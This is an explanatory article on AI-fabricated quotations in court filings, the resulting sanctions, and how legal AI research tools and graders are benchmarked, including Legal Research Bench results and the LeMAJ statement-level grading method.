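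In December 2025 the court ordered her to explain that brief. In *Fletcher v. Experian Information Solutions*, Chief Judge Elrod (2026) lists 16 fabricated quotations and five other serious misstatements. For example, the brief quoted the Supreme Court as writing "Sanctions must not be used as mere fee-shifting devices", but that sentence does not appear in the cited case. The brief said that a 1983 decision had reversed a sanction, when it had upheld one. It also said that Bridgecrest had never formally served its request for sanctions, but Bridgecrest had.

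The cases on the court's list are real, so a search for invented cases would not have flagged them. The errors appear only when somebody compares the brief with the opinions and the case record, as the judges did. Elrod does not mention any warning from the other side, and the lawyer said she learned of the errors from the court, three months after filing.

In her first reply, she blamed "publicly available versions of the cases" and did not mention AI. When the judges asked which versions, she named six services. The judges searched the case summaries on three of them and did not find the quotations. Google Scholar has no such summaries, and the other two are generative AI products. She then admitted using AI, but only to organize her arguments and shorten paragraphs.

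The judges did not believe her. They found that AI had drafted much or all of the brief and that she had not checked it, and they fined her $2,500. Elrod adds that the fine would probably have been lower if she had been candid. Because she had not checked the brief herself, the judges had to check the citations, question her twice and search the databases she named before ruling.

### Who notices

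In *Noland v. Land of the Free*, where the California court set out its rule on reading citations, 21 of the 23 case quotations in a lawyer's opening brief were fabricated. The other side apparently learned this only when the court raised it. WisBlawg (2025), a law library's blog, reports that the court therefore refused to make the lawyer pay the other side's fees, but fined him $10,000.

That lawyer had tried to check his work. According to Mixon's *Four AIs, 21 fabrications, one $10,000 sanction*, he used ChatGPT to improve the brief and then ran it through Claude, Gemini and Grok, but the fabrications remained. Invented quotations usually sound right, and that is all a chatbot can judge if it doesn't look up the court opinion.

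Opponents sometimes catch the errors. In *Fivehouse v. U.S. Department of Defense* (2026), the plaintiff pointed out that a government lawyer's filing contained fabricated quotations, and the judge confirmed this. In a Louisiana case described in The Straits Times' *Courts cracking down on error-strewn AI-assisted legal briefs* (2026), a law clerk found invented quotations in a draft. The lawyer asked Claude to correct them and filed the result without reading it. The judge then found seven more invented or misrepresented quotations.

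### What the official-looking count leaves out

The researcher Damien Charlotin keeps a public database of court decisions about AI-invented material. It listed 2,184 cases on October 10, 2026, of which 1,492 were in the United States, according to the legal data company Vaquill (2026). People representing themselves account for 885 of the US cases and lawyers for 587. The lawyers' cases rose from 14 in 2024 to 207 in 2025 and 361 in 2026 up to that date.

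A case normally enters Charlotin's database only if a court found or implied that someone relied on invented material. Charlotin states that the full number of fake citations is necessarily larger than the number recorded. Contracts, advice letters and settlement offers rarely come before a judge, so errors in them would mostly go unrecorded. The database also can't be used to calculate an error rate, because nobody knows how many filings were written with AI. The rise in recorded cases since 2024 could reflect more use of AI, more suspicion among judges, or both.

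Most of the recorded errors are also easy to detect. Legal Reader's *AI “Hallucinations” Are Now Showing Up in Court Filings* (2026) summarizes an analysis of 3,609 errors. Invented cases made up 53% and false quotations 20%, so searching for a case name or a phrase could have exposed nearly three-quarters of the errors. Nearly all the rest (26%) were misdescriptions of real cases, which someone can find only by reading the cases.

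Other errors are more common than that. Hicks describes research by Harvey in which even the strongest models sometimes wrote briefs that conceded points unnecessarily, dropped strong arguments from earlier filings or relied on decisions that courts had set aside. A judge has little reason to punish a lawyer for conceding too much, and the opponent benefits from not mentioning it.

### Tests of legal research tools

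To prevent invented citations, companies sell research tools that look up real documents before answering. An early independent test by Magesh and colleagues at Stanford showed that this reduces the problem but does not eliminate it. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) puts the tools' hallucination rates at 17% to 33%.

A Thomson Reuters tool had the highest error rate in the Stanford test. The company responded that its internal testing had found an error rate of 10%, Guha and colleagues report, but outsiders could not compare the two figures because they did not know how the company had built its test. Both could be right if the Stanford questions were harder.

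An easy test can also make a product look good. Another company, Paxton AI, announced more than 94% accuracy on a "Stanford Hallucination Benchmark". Paxton tested whether its product could tell if one case had explicitly overruled another. Guha and colleagues note that even simple programs that look only at which words appear get nearly all such questions right.

Those results are now mainly of historical interest. In October 2025 Vals AI tested three legal products and ChatGPT on 200 US legal research questions, according to Legal IT Insider's *Vals AI’s benchmarking report for legal research is out*. LawNext's *Vals AI’s Latest Benchmark Finds Legal and General AI Now Outperform Lawyers* (2025) reports that the AI tools were more accurate than a group of lawyers. But Thomson Reuters and LexisNexis did not take part, and vLex withdrew before publication, so the results exclude the three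 largest AI legal research platforms.

Legal Research Bench is harder and more current. Each model can search case law and the web for up to three hours per question. Practising lawyers write the questions, the reference answers and the rubrics, which average about nine required points. A model grades the answers. As in Harvey's benchmark, an answer that misses any required point gets no credit in the main score.

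On November 5, 2026, Gemini 4 Carbon led with 55.77%. The published percentages fit a set of 208 questions, so Gemini passed 116 of them. Muse Spark 1.3 Max, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Fable 5.1 each passed 115, while GPT-6 Astra passed 82. The top four were effectively tied, and even the leader did not completely answer almost half of the questions.

The averages across the models tested show which kinds of research are hardest:

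| What the question requires | Questions passed |
|---|---|
| Working out how regulations apply | 37.8% |
| Deciding whether a rule is still valid or how it has changed | 27.3% |
| Interpreting a statute | 26.4% |
| Applying precedent to the facts | 25.5% |
| Reconciling several authorities, such as conflicting decisions | 20.7% |
| All questions | 28.4% |

Models do about as well on questions about whether law is still valid as on the rest, so checking validity does not seem to be a special weakness. On average they do worst on questions that require reconciling several authorities, and every model scored lower on those than on the others. A lawyer can use a citator to find out that two courts disagree, but not to find out which one the judge in her case will follow.

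Models do far better when a question has a fixed answer. Claude Fable 5 scores 88.56% on Vals AI's *LegalBench* (2026), a leaderboard for an older collection of legal reasoning tasks, but 49.52% on Legal Research Bench. Some of that gap arises because Legal Research Bench gives no partial credit, and models often meet most of a rubric but miss one or two points.

The lawyers' reference answers average 536 words and cite an average of 6.2 sources. Most models write much more and cite more sources, which gives the reader more to check. Muse Spark 1.3 Max produces its answer in about five minutes for 59 cents, but checking even 6.2 sources at 20 minutes each would take about two hours and cost around $260 at the lower of JudgmentBench's rates.

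### Splitting an answer into statements

A lawyer who grades a long answer with a single mark has to combine its correct statements, mistakes and omissions. For *LeMAJ (Legal LLM-as-a-Judge)*, Enguehard, Van Ermengem and colleagues (2025) asked four lawyers how they review other people's work. The lawyers typically checked one assertion at a time and then looked for anything missing.

The researchers built a model grader that works the same way. Given a contract, a question and an answer, it splits the answer into self-contained statements and labels each one correct, incorrect or irrelevant. It then adds any important statement the answer left out and labels it missing.

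In one example, the question is about the payment terms in a service contract. The answer makes three statements: the terms depend on a schedule in another document, the customer must pay invoices within 45 days, and an order form may set different terms. The grader marked the first two correct and the third irrelevant. It added as missing that the supplier may suspend its services if the customer pays late. The scores are:

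correctness = correct / (correct + incorrect) = 2/2 = 1

precision = correct / (correct + irrelevant) = 2/3

recall = correct / (correct + missing) = 2/3

The overall relevance score, an F1 that combines precision and recall, is 0.67 here. A lawyer could easily object to one of the labels, since an order form with different terms might change the 45-day deadline.

Enguehard and colleagues tested whether this method makes human experts more consistent. Two legal experts reviewed 150 answers about contracts, once by giving overall marks on a five-point scale and once by labelling the separate statements. The published rates imply these counts:

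| | Experts agreed with overall marks | Experts agreed with separate statements |
|---|---|---|
| Correctness | 115 of 150 (77%) | 132 of 150 (88%) |
| Relevance | 80 of 150 (53%) | 81 of 150 (54%) |

Splitting the answers therefore helped with factual questions but made almost no difference to what the experts considered relevant. Most of the answers were entirely correct, so much of the agreement on correctness could have occurred by chance. The gain of 17 answers is still useful, and when experts disagree about relevance, the labels at least show which statement they disagree about.

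The method could also save lawyers time by sending them only doubtful answers. Enguehard and colleagues estimate that skipping answers with a perfect correctness score and a high relevance score could save lawyers up to 50% of their reviewing time on the researchers' own contracts and up to 30% on the public ones. But the larger saving is on the contracts where the evidence for trusting the grader is weaker. The grader's correctness scores correlated with the experts' at only 0.26 on the researchers' own contracts, compared with 0.70 on the public ones. The 0.26 may make the grader look worse than it is, because a few disagreements can lower a correlation sharply when almost every answer is correct.

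The method works best when one document contains everything relevant. The grader can read a whole contract to look for omissions, but it would have to redo the research to find what a research answer left out.

### Why winning is a poor measure of quality

Court decisions are an imperfect outcome measure for law, because a side can win despite filing invented quotations. In *Fletcher v. Experian Information Solutions* (2026), the side that filed 16 of them won its appeal on January 6, when the Fifth Circuit cancelled the whole $33,000 order.

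The trial judge had asked only whether the allegations were false, without giving the lawyer a proper chance to explain how he had investigated them. The judge had also ordered payment to Experian under a law against needlessly prolonging a case, which does not cover starting a baseless one. Fletcher's side is $33,000 better off for now, though the brief cost its author $2,500. The trial court may impose sanctions again after a fair hearing.

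According to one of the invented quotations, people must have notice and a chance to respond before a court punishes them. The appeals court ruled on essentially that ground, citing real cases. The brief was therefore right about an important point of law, although its evidence was invented. Charlotin told AFP, in the report The Straits Times published, that lawyers sometimes win despite hallucinations because they are right on the merits.

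Yang and colleagues explain why case outcomes are unsuitable for testing graders. They cite a 2022 study by Tippett and colleagues to support the point that strong briefs can lose because of bad facts or a judge's preferences, while weaker ones can win when the law clearly favours them. If researchers showed lawyers two opposing briefs and asked which came from the winning side, a lawyer might guess correctly just by recognizing the stronger facts, or guess wrong despite being an excellent judge of legal writing.

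Cases that settle have no verdict, and a verdict may not show how much money and time the client spent to get it. If a dismissed employee refuses an $80,000 settlement and wins $120,000 three years later, but spends an extra $45,000 on legal fees, the court record shows a win even though she ends up with $5,000 less than she was offered.

A randomized trial of AI help could deal with some of this, because it would balance case strength and the choice of judges between the groups. Detecting a rise in the win rate from 50% to 55% would take about 1,560 decided cases per group, by the formula used for the Penda trial. The trial would also have to record settlements, costs and delay, since the help might affect whether people settle.

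Lawsuits also differ from medicine in having an opponent. When a tenant wins an eviction case, the landlord loses. If both sides started using the same excellent tool, their briefs could improve greatly while each side won as often as before.

### Whether clients are better off

None of the legal tests described here tracked what happened to clients. The closest is an evaluation of 23 models by Vals AI and NextLadder Ventures, which concerns people with civil legal problems who need to know where to start. EconoTimes' *AI Legal Benchmark Finds Local Referrals Lag Behind Legal Explanations* (2026) reports that models met only 30% to 50% of the criteria for directing users to local services, and did better at explaining the law. This weakness matters because someone facing eviction may need a legal aid office's phone number more than an account of housing law. But the evaluation still grades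 answers rather than outcomes, and the Oxford study showed how much can go wrong between a good answer and what the user does.

Charlotin's database can't fill the gap either. It records self-represented people whose filings contained invented cases, but not, for example, a tenant who avoided losing by default because a chatbot told her to respond to the lawsuit in time. It also doesn't show how the people it lists would have fared without AI, and many of them could not have afforded a lawyer. To find out, researchers could randomly offer AI help to some of the people who contact a court's self-help centre, then check whether participants met their deadlines, what they won or paid, and how long their cases took. Court records would supply many of those facts, but researchers would have to ask participants about private settlements.
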